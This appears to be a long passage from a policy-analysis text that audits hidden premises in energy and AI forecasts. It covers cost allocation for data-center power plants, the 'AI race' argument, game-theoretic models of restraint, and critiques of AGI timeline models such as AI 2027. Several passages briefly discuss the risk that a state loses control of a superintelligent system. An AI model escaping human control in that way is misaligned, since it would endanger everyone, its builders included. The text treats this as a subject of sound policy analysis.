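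### Who should pay if the load does not come

Back-testing can show how often load forecasts have been wrong, but not who ought to bear the cost of the next error. Utilities seldom address that question in their stated assumptions, but the rules already assign the cost. When a regulator approves a power plant based on a load forecast and the demand doesn't appear, all customers normally keep paying for the plant through their rates. The hidden premise is that existing customers ought to bear the risk of a wrong forecast. In Washington State, lenders who had financed nuclear reactors bore part of the loss instead.

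Minimum-payment tariffs replace that premise with a different, quantified one. The customer agrees to pay for a set percentage of its contracted capacity whether or not it uses the power. London Economics found minimums between 50% and 85%, with contract terms as short as one year and proposed terms as long as 30.

The percentage alone is a poor guide to who carries the risk. Suppose a utility builds a 1 GW gas plant for one data center at $2,400 per kilowatt, a recent price that London Economics quotes from the head of the power company NextEra. The plant costs $2.4 billion, which the utility recovers evenly over 30 years. The contract has an 80% minimum payment for 12 years, and the data center never opens. Ignoring interest, the developer pays 80% of the cost for 12 of the 30 years, or 32% of the total. Other customers pay the remaining $1.6 billion or so, unless the utility can sell the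 plant's output to somebody else. For the developer to carry the whole risk, the contract would need a 100% minimum for 30 years, or an exit fee equal to the unpaid cost. Even a data center that opens on time may not last as long as the plant, since London Economics puts the life of a data center at about 15 years.

People can reasonably disagree about the right share. One view is that whoever causes a cost should pay it. It could also be fair for other customers to share some of the risk because, as London Economics acknowledges, a large customer that stays can lower everyone's rates by spreading fixed costs over more sales. A third view is that the utility's shareholders should pay more, because they profit from the investment.

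*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that data centers don't have to raise household bills. It points out that similar growth has not led to similar price increases in every region, and attributes part of the difference to regions where utilities pay generators a reservation fee based on forecasts. This is a good argument that higher bills aren't inevitable, but it also means that in those regions an inflated forecast can cost customers money before anyone builds a data center.

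Several AI companies have publicly pledged that their data centers will not push up other people's bills. The pledges make explicit the premise that the company should pay its own way, and they make it harder for a utility to treat the opposite as normal. An auditor still has to ask whether a pledge covers a plant built for a data center that the company later cancels, and whether anyone can enforce the pledge. The auditor can settle both questions from a contract approved by a regulator, but usually can't settle either from a press release. The developer applying for the connection may also be a different firm from the AI company that made the pledge.

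The choice of who pays also changes the forecast. In Ohio, the requests shrank once developers had to commit money to them. A utility that publishes expected load without stating the contract terms leaves out one of the forecast's inputs. It could publish two forecasts, one under the present terms and one in which developers bear the full cost of unused plants. The difference would show regulators how much of the expected load depends on other customers bearing the risk.

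## Testing the premise that an AI race must be won

Asking who should pay for an unused power plant makes sense only if the cost matters. Somebody who believes that the country must win an AI race may think it hardly does. The Department of Energy brought such a race into its 2025 grid report without listing it as an assumption, and other officials cite one as the reason why power plants, data centers or looser permitting rules cannot wait. "We must win the AI race" sounds like one premise, but it combines at least six claims:

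| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| There is a race | Empirical | The rival is pursuing something else |
| It has a finish, or the leader stays ahead for long | Empirical | Rivals copy each advance within months |
| The lead is worth a great deal | Mixed | Followers gain almost as much as the leader |
| One side's gain is the other's loss | Mixed | Both sides would do better by holding back |
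| The proposed measure changes who leads | Empirical | The same country would lead without it |
| The gain outweighs the costs and risks of speed | Normative, with empirical inputs | People who accept every estimate still reject the trade |

Two of the claims mix predictions with value judgments. How much a lead would add to a country's income is a prediction, but how much extra value its citizens should place on being first is a normative judgment. Likewise, a rival's loss counts as a gain only for someone who cares about relative power.

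An auditor should also ask what a country would lead in. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for the United States to have the largest AI ecosystem, build the most powerful systems and lead the world in applying them. These goals can require different policies. According to the plan, "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organizations, is what holds AI back today. If so, helping hospitals use AI might do more for the American lead than building a new gas plant. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly argues that the countries with the best models will not necessarily gain the most economically.

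In the military version of the premise, the prize is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. Mateusz, a researcher who studied the argument at the think tank Convergence Analysis, finds four theses in it: AI could give a superpower such an advantage, it would be good for the United States to get it first, the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and trying is its best option even after rivals react. People usually argue about the rivals' reaction and pay less attention to the other theses, including the plainly normative one that American dominance would be good.

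Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AI is heading toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), whether catching up with a breakthrough is hard, and whether China is racing. If all three answers are yes, they think Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. If China is not racing, they doubt Washington would need one. Someone who is 80% sure of each yes, and treats the questions as independent, should put the chance that all three are yes at about 51%. The questions are not fully independent, since China's choice depends partly on how hard it expects catching up to be. Whatever the answers, Sullivan and Feldman keep the premise that success partly means extending American advantages over China.

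### How the premise changes the numbers

Planners normally base estimates of a country's power needs on what its customers will use. In a race, they may base them on what the rival is building. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), a RAND working paper, reports that China has added about 50 GW of generating capacity a year since 2010 and the United States about 1 GW. It concludes that the United States may need to build much more to keep its lead in AI. The paper does not propose matching China, but doing so would require 250 GW in five years, five times the data-center growth in the Department of Energy's model. China's new plants also supply its factories and homes, and its grid cannot carry all the renewable power they produce. American electricity use barely grew for most of that period, so the United States had little reason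 to build.

The premise also sets a deadline. The White House complains that permitting rules make it almost impossible to build "with the speed that is required", but its chapter on infrastructure gives no date. The date determines which options count. If the power has to arrive by 2030, a gas plant that takes four years to plan and build would barely be ready in time, and a long transmission line would not be. Kalra and colleagues cite a line from Wyoming to the Southwest that took more than 15 years to go from proposal to groundbreaking. An old coal plant kept open would meet any deadline. With a deadline of 2040, planners would have to compare all of these on cost and pollution. Some who want the United States to win imply a later date, including the consultancy American Global Strategies (2026), which calls the race "a marathon, not a sprint".

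Smaller options can also drop out of the analysis, because a planner who thinks the race must be won has no reason to calculate what happens if the country serves half of the demand. Virginia's legislative audit commission did consider this. According to Marciniak's (2026) summary in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, the commission found that the state's electricity use could double within ten years if nothing held demand back, mainly because of data centers, and that meeting even half of that demand would be difficult. Legislators could therefore consider a smaller plan, knowing that it would also be difficult.

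The options a planner leaves out may include other people's projects. Marciniak also describes west London, where some housing developers learned from 2022 on that they might wait until 2037 for a grid connection, partly because data centers had taken up capacity. A forecast that considers only AI's needs gives those homes no weight.

### What the lead would have to be worth

A break-even calculation makes some of these judgments explicit. Let C be the cost of a measure, Δp the resulting increase in the chance of leading, and V the value of leading compared with not leading. The measure pays for itself if Δp × V is greater than C, so the lead must be worth more than C ÷ Δp. If a program costs $100 billion and raises the chance of leading by 2 percentage points, the lead must be worth more than $100 billion ÷ 0.02, or $5 trillion, which is about a sixth of annual US economic output.

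V is the difference in value between coming first and coming second, and it is easy to exaggerate by counting the whole value of AI instead. If AI will add $20 trillion to American incomes if the United States leads and $18 trillion if it follows, V is $2 trillion and the program is worth $40 billion, less than half its cost. Using the whole $20 trillion as V would put the program's value at $400 billion.

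How long the lead lasts matters too. Ignoring interest, a lead worth $5 trillion has to bring in $250 billion a year if it lasts 20 years, but the entire $5 trillion in one year if rivals then catch up. A rival may also respond to the program by speeding up, which shrinks Δp. And if haste makes accidents more likely, the expected damage belongs on the cost side. The figures below are invented:

| Case | The lead must be worth more than |
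|---|---|
| $100 billion buys 2 percentage points | $5 trillion |
| Haste also adds a 0.1-point chance of a $50 trillion accident | $7.5 trillion |
| The rival's response cuts the gain to 0.5 points | $20 trillion |
| Both | $30 trillion |

Reports seldom give either Δp or V. In the introduction to its plan, the White House promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance, but does not estimate how much leading the race would add to them.

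The formula also shows why a very large V does little to help choose between measures. Keeping the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open cost more than $248 million by June 2026. If the lead is worth $5 trillion, that spending was worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of leading by 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. Almost any measure that helps at all passes such a test, so the auditor has to ask whether it helps and whether the same money would help more elsewhere. The White House calls victory "imperative", which amounts to setting no limit on V. But it also promises everyone a reliable and affordable grid, which implies a limit, because an unlimited V would justify blacking out homes to run data centers.

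### The case for racing

The White House argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. When it published its AI plan in July 2025, The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought officials were not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. Their agreement is some evidence that the competition is real, but a planner cannot infer from it how much to spend.

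The military argument is stronger. A country can try to win back a lost market, but it may never recover if a rival gains complete military dominance. Even a small chance of that could justify a large expense. In the formula, V then includes the value of avoiding this disaster as well as the prize. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain that the argument works only under two conditions. Superintelligence must bring a very sudden leap in military power, because rivals can match gradual gains, and it must undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. An auditor can check whether a report defends either condition.

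Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept that superintelligence could be decisive but reject a bid for dominance. They argue that a state that loses control of such a system endangers everyone, while one that keeps control threatens its rivals' survival. Either way, rivals have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want states to keep the threat credible to deter any attempt at dominance. They still place great value on a strong position in AI, and want countries to compete by making AI chips at home and using AI in their armed forces.

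*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrent threats could lead to military escalation. If companies made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles could deter them. Deterrence would also slow down the country that practices it, so a government cannot use it to justify building as fast as possible.

### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman take the racers' assumptions as given and argue that those assumptions count against racing. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, rivals might go to war to stop it. If it could overwhelm a great power's army, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. Whoever controlled it could also dominate their own country, endangering the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds the more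 immediate danger that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Here are some invented scores for the United States:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
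| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 1 |

Racing while China holds back scores 3, less than the 4 for joint restraint, because it risks war and loss of control. If p is the chance that China holds back, restraint scores 4p on average and racing scores 3p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. If racing alone scores 5 instead, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because racing then scores 4p + 1, which is more than 4p for every p. People who agree about p can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how good it would be to win alone.

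The racers' fear still matters in a trust dilemma. If holding back while China races scores −10 instead of 0, the United States should hold back only if it is about 92% sure that China will too. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could provide enough confidence, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That may be too optimistic, since Hendrycks and colleagues observe that several corporations are already financing projects aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors might struggle to tell those projects from the companies' ordinary products. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore how self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

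Other critics object to the metaphor itself. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual one, such as cutting corners on safety. Talk of a race can also help start one, because each side takes the other's investment as a sign of hostility. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes essays from a Cambridge University project that make the same point. If these critics are right, a forecaster who writes "China will race, so we must" may make China more likely to race.

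Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, focus on what the race metaphor leaves out. They think an American lead is worth having, but that policies to pursue it should face the same cost-benefit analysis as any others. They quote Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is imperfect when an AI's behavior does not fully match human intentions. Hegseth states his premise openly, but the quotation contains no estimate of either risk.

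In *Data Centers Aren't the Future of American Prosperity*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Kneese and Woluchem (2025) dispute that building data centers quickly makes the country safer. They argue that American data centers depend on chips and minerals from abroad, and that faster permitting lets builders skip assessments of local environmental harm. The environmental harm is a real drawback, but the dependence is a weaker objection, since building more slowly would not reduce it and the White House also wants to make chips at home. Kneese and Woluchem also repeat the Department of Energy's hundredfold increase in outages as if it were a plain forecast, though the figure is no more reliable when critics use it.

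Critics can treat the future as settled too. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared manifestos from people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, people who want to speed up its development, and people concerned with its present harms. They found that all three tend to present AI's course as fixed, which narrows the policies readers consider. They analyzed only one text from each group, so this is weak evidence about the groups as a whole.

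### The evidence on China, copying and restraint

According to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), China has aimed since 2017 to be the global leader in AI by 2030. That is good evidence of competition, but "global leader" could mean many things. Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, the Chinese Communist Party had taken no clear position on seeking decisive dominance through AI and seemed more interested in specific applications. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, but the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China's government intended to seek a decisive advantage through human-level AI. Public statements cannot rule out a secret program, though, and China could change course quickly if it saw the United States pulling ahead.

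Recent history suggests that leads in software are short. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which the companies could use to train their own models. Some leads in hardware have lasted decades, such as the lead in machines that print the most advanced chips. The best argument for a lasting lead in AI is that systems able to improve themselves could keep pulling further ahead. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow that process, but even a lead of a few months could matter a lot if progress were fast enough.

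The evidence suggests that the United States leads China in computing power. Kneese and Woluchem put the electrical capacity of American data centers in 2025 at 1.6 times China's, though their figure includes data centers that do no AI work. In its plan, the White House says the United States currently leads the world in data center construction and computing hardware performance. Sullivan and Feldman write that American export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips.

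This evidence bears on whether a measure would change who leads. If China is short of chips rather than power, the 50 GW of power plants it builds each year is weak evidence of how close it is to overtaking the United States. An extra American power plant would help the United States keep its lead only if companies had chips waiting for electricity, but CNAS has described a shortage of chips. Power could become the tighter limit by the time a new plant opened, so a report that recommends building one should estimate when that will happen.

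Some people who urged speed have since argued for limits. In 2023 the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang insisted that the United States had to "move fastest on the technology" (quoted in Mateusz). By 2025 he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and a third writer, and in it they warn that a race for dominance endangers every state. This is weak evidence against the claim that nobody in the industry would ever support holding back, because a paper commits Wang to little, he does not speak for a government, and all three writers still want countries to compete.

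Governments that wanted to hold back would also have to check that the other side was complying. Sullivan and Feldman consider an agreement on mutual restraint plausible if both countries are racing toward superintelligence, but they expect it to be fragile because the two distrust each other, verification is hard, and cheating might bring large gains. They think a deal might be more workable if breakthroughs were easy to copy, since both countries would then fear that terrorists and rogue states could get the technology. In the trust dilemma, weak verification does little to raise p, and a large enough reward for cheating turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

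## Auditing forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Governments need to know how long they have, whether they want to race or negotiate. Forecasters try to predict when "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, will arrive. No forecaster has a track record on this question, because AGI hasn't arrived yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the forecasters' methods for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked it.

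### Five ways to estimate a date

Expert surveys collect dates or probabilities from AI researchers. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median researcher estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey the year before. Repeated surveys show how opinion is changing. But people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work on it, and past forecasters tended to predict AGI in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they were asked.

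Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets reward accuracy. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions such as geopolitics. After months of discussion, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI's dangers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Such sites need questions that somebody can settle, so they define AGI narrowly, which probably makes their dates earlier.

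Computing-based models estimate how much computing power advanced AI would need, usually by comparison with the human brain, and calculate when developers could afford it. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model had a median of about 2050, and analysts using newer data in such models get about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in the biological estimates can move the date by decades.

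Some forecasts extrapolate a measured trend. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. To get a date for AGI from this trend, a forecaster has to decide how long a time horizon is enough.

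Narrative scenarios tell one possible future as a story. They can show how events interact, which a single curve cannot, but every added detail makes the whole story less likely. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. One of them, Eli Lifland, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the exact goal that its fictional AI ends up with. If three independent details each have a 20% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is less than 1%.

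### What counts as arrival

The dates differ partly because the forecasters are predicting different events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, polled a new panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| What arrives | Who forecast it | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do any coding task as well as a top engineer, much faster and cheaper | Forecasters for *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 2028, 2030 and 2033 |
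| AGI, as Metaculus defines it | Metaculus users, early 2026 | About 2033 |
| AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2026 | Superforecasters 2047, experts 2050 |
| Machines that outperform people at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The last two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. But respondents to Grace's survey were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and machines that outperform people at every task could do every job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. Changing how the question is asked can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues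 also define the 2047 milestone in two ways, as outperforming people at every task and as doing most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar.

The panel's dates are conditional on the milestone arriving this century. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that it will and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2050. The expert's overall probability of arrival by 2050 is then 40%, so it would be wrong to report that "experts expect it by 2050."

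Choosing which event to forecast also means deciding what matters. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", which counts paid work and leaves out a parent caring for a child at home. An agency that worries about biological weapons would want the date of the first dangerous capability, which could come before AGI under any definition. A labor ministry would want the date when wages or jobs start to change. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: the first system with a capability, its wide deployment, and measurable effects on society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. A government that prepares for only one of these dates puts some people's problems ahead of others'.

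### The model behind *AI 2027*

In the story, an American company automates coding and then AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows. Whether humanity survives depends on what governments do. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Among the supporting forecasts on the site, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder". It defines this as an AI system that the company could run as 30 copies for every human engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

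The simpler of their two models begins with METR's trend. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic assumed a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of working time, and Lifland assumed 10 years. They assigned a probability of 45% to 50% to steady doubling, 40% to 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to a slowdown.

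If the first doubling takes T months, then on the accelerating curve n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The total can never exceed 10T, or 45 months, however large n becomes. These figures leave out the model's later adjustments:

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
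| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 trillion years | 52.8 | 238 months | 45 months |

A computational physicist who writes as titotal found this property. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), a reader also reports lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still getting 2026 as the most likely arrival date. Accepting the accelerating curve therefore nearly settles the date, whatever today's systems can do.

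Lifland and Jurkovic defended the accelerating curve by arguing that recent doublings had been faster, and that for people the step from a one-month task to a two-month task is smaller than the step from a one-day task to a two-day task. titotal replied that many curves accelerate. Two of them, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

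The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research long before it replaces the researchers. When titotal removed this assumption from the more complex model, which Lifland preferred, Lifland's median moved by four years. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a coding error that had exaggerated the effect and shifted the median by about nine months.

Other complaints concerned presentation. The complex model took its name partly from a curve fitted to a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation never used that curve. Lifland and Jurkovic instead entered their own dates, which Lifland said the curve had "informed". A graph that the team shared widely had not come from the model either, and Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative. titotal also wrongly claimed that the write-up had left out one of the inputs, and withdrew the claim.

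### Replies and revisions

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and promised to fix most of the errors. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and their model the best available. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. This objection is fair when the data are noisy, but it doesn't justify using a curve that guarantees the conclusion.

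Lifland's median in the complex model moved from December 2028 to March 2030 in the May 2025 revision. A rebuilt version, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original, largely because the project now expected less help from AI. By August 2026 the dates had moved slightly earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a guide, since nobody knows which horizon would mean full automation.

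Kokotajlo and his team now give the most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today and expects full automation at about 20, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates. But he had supplied the parameters for all three, and the team acknowledges that it may have subconsciously favored its existing views.

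The scenario has been more accurate than the model behind it. The team itself estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. A forecast can be nearly right for reasons its model doesn't capture, so an auditor should grade the scenario and the model separately.

### Separating the scenario's premises

| Premise | Kind | What its authors did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons grow ever faster | Empirical | Stated it, then came to rely on it less |
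| AI greatly speeds up research before it automates it | Empirical | Stated it, then weakened it |
| No government or company slows AI down | Empirical | Stated it in the model, but later used it inconsistently |
| China is close behind and racing | Empirical | Built it into the story |
| The arrival of automated coders is the date people most need | Normative | Left it unstated |
| The danger justifies government limits on AI | Normative | Argued for it in later proposals |

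The third premise changes what the dates mean. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit that they had not been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Their supplementary material implied that the forecasts did, but some of the forecasters were assuming the opposite. The dates are now projections of what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who wants a forecast would have to add the chance that somebody intervenes.

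The US-China race in *AI 2027* comes from outside the model. The team has run more than 30 versions of a wargame with players who include congressional staffers and researchers from leading AI companies. *AI 2027* explains that the game starts after a US company has built a superhuman coder, with China "hot on their tail" and holding a stolen copy. Players can learn from this how to manage a race, but not whether one would have happened. In the scenario, China's government consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026. The August 2026 update counts that prediction as a miss so far, though the gap between Chinese and American models was close to what the scenario predicted.

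The normative premises matter more now that the forecasters give policy advice. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published proposals for pacing American AI development in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. The forecast dates alone do not support a slower pace, because someone who accepted every date but feared Chinese dominance more than loss of control could use them to argue for going faster.

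### Slow forecasts that events overtook

Sceptics' forecasts need the same checks, and many have done worse. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

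*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July.

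Scoring December forecasts in July slightly biases the result toward underestimates, because a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until December. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue at the leading AI companies may yet prove too high. The result also depends on which forecasts are scored. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Neither the timing nor the sample explains misses as large as the one in mathematics.

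In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) found overconfidence in every direction. He asked people for ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer, and many gave ranges so narrow that, on one question, at most half of the respondents could be right whatever happened.

An auditor should somewhat discount the 2047 median of the superforecasters on the 2026 panel, because superforecasters have predicted slower progress than occurred on questions that have already resolved. But the target covers every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the one that is hardest for AI, and rapid progress in mathematics is only weak evidence about when that will be reached.

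### The premise that institutions set the pace

Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This is the best evidence for the position of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. The breakthroughs in mathematics do not contradict this view, since proofs are checkable.

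Their main empirical premise is that organizations will absorb AI slowly. History supports this. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains in American factories came two to four decades after electricity did. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and more capable systems might help organizations adopt them. AI companies can also automate their own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence.

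Some evidence for slow adoption is already out of date. METR found that experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025 worked 19% slower, although they believed they were 20% faster. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 4% to 20% faster. METR considered this estimate too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

Anyone who concludes that governments can wait relies on a normative premise. Sarma and colleagues pair the slow-transformation view with "reactive labor policy", meaning governments respond once jobs are visibly changing. That is reasonable only if late help does little harm to the first people who lose their jobs, or if their losses matter less than the downsides of preparing too early. Kapoor and colleagues urge institutional reform rather than waiting, and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's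 risks. But calling resilience neglected implies that it deserves more effort than it gets, which is partly a value judgment too.

Calling institutions slow can also hide a choice. A hospital that takes three years to approve an AI system delays the system's benefits but may catch its errors. The scenario assumes that governments will not slow AI down, and sceptics assume that institutions will change about as slowly as they have in the past. People can choose differently in both cases, and a published forecast may help persuade them to.

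### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict, an effect social scientists call reflexivity. Moore's Law began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip, and the chip industry then planned its research around it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. Forecasts of imminent AGI can work the same way by attracting money and talent, while a warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts.

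Suppose a forecaster gives automated coders a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows AI down and a 10% chance if governments do. The chance of a slowdown is 10% if the forecaster publishes nothing, and it rises by 5 percentage points for every 10 points in the published figure. Before publication, the overall chance of arrival by 2030 is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%. If the forecaster publishes 37%, the chance of a slowdown rises to 28.5% and the overall chance of arrival falls to about 31%. Only a forecast of about 32% remains correct after people react to it. The two conditional figures, 40% and 10%, are more useful than any single number because a government can use them to see how much a slowdown would change the chance of arrival.

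A forecaster who expects to influence policy should therefore publish the conditions and, where possible, a figure for each main choice. The headline needs equal care. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that the scenario's title named a year earlier than its authors' median dates, so events would seem to refute the warning just before people needed it. One of the authors replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely year for each of them. Both statements were true, but readers couldn't be expected to distinguish a most likely year from a median. Newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported a delay. The team corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and admitted that it had not displayed its medians prominently.

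Douglas's limit on the role of values applies here too. Wanting to prevent a dangerous future is a good reason to write about it, but not to raise its forecast probability. Inflating that probability would also make the next warning less credible.

Reflexivity also makes forecasts harder to grade. If governments slow AI and automated coders arrive in 2032, an auditor could not fairly judge the faster projection right or wrong, because it was conditional on no slowdown. The auditor could still grade the predictions that came due before the slowdown, such as those for revenue and test scores.

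## Building scenarios that start from different premises

After writing down a hidden premise, an auditor still has to find out how much depends on it. They can do this by building a scenario in which the premise is false, or in which people hold a different value, and checking whether the recommendation still follows.

Corporate and military planners already test their plans against alternative futures, mostly to avoid surprises. Their methods need some changes before they can be used to test values.

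### Scenario planning in the Shell tradition

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made scenario planning famous, and Peter Schwartz, who had worked there, popularized it in his 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*. Planners in this tradition usually work like this:

1. State the decision.
2. List the driving forces, meaning the outside trends and events that affect how the decision will turn out.
3. Pick out the forces that are both important and hard to predict, called critical uncertainties.
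4. Use the two most critical uncertainties as the axes of a 2×2 grid.
5. Write a story for each of the four cells and see how the decision fares in it.
6. Choose events to watch for that would show which story is coming true.

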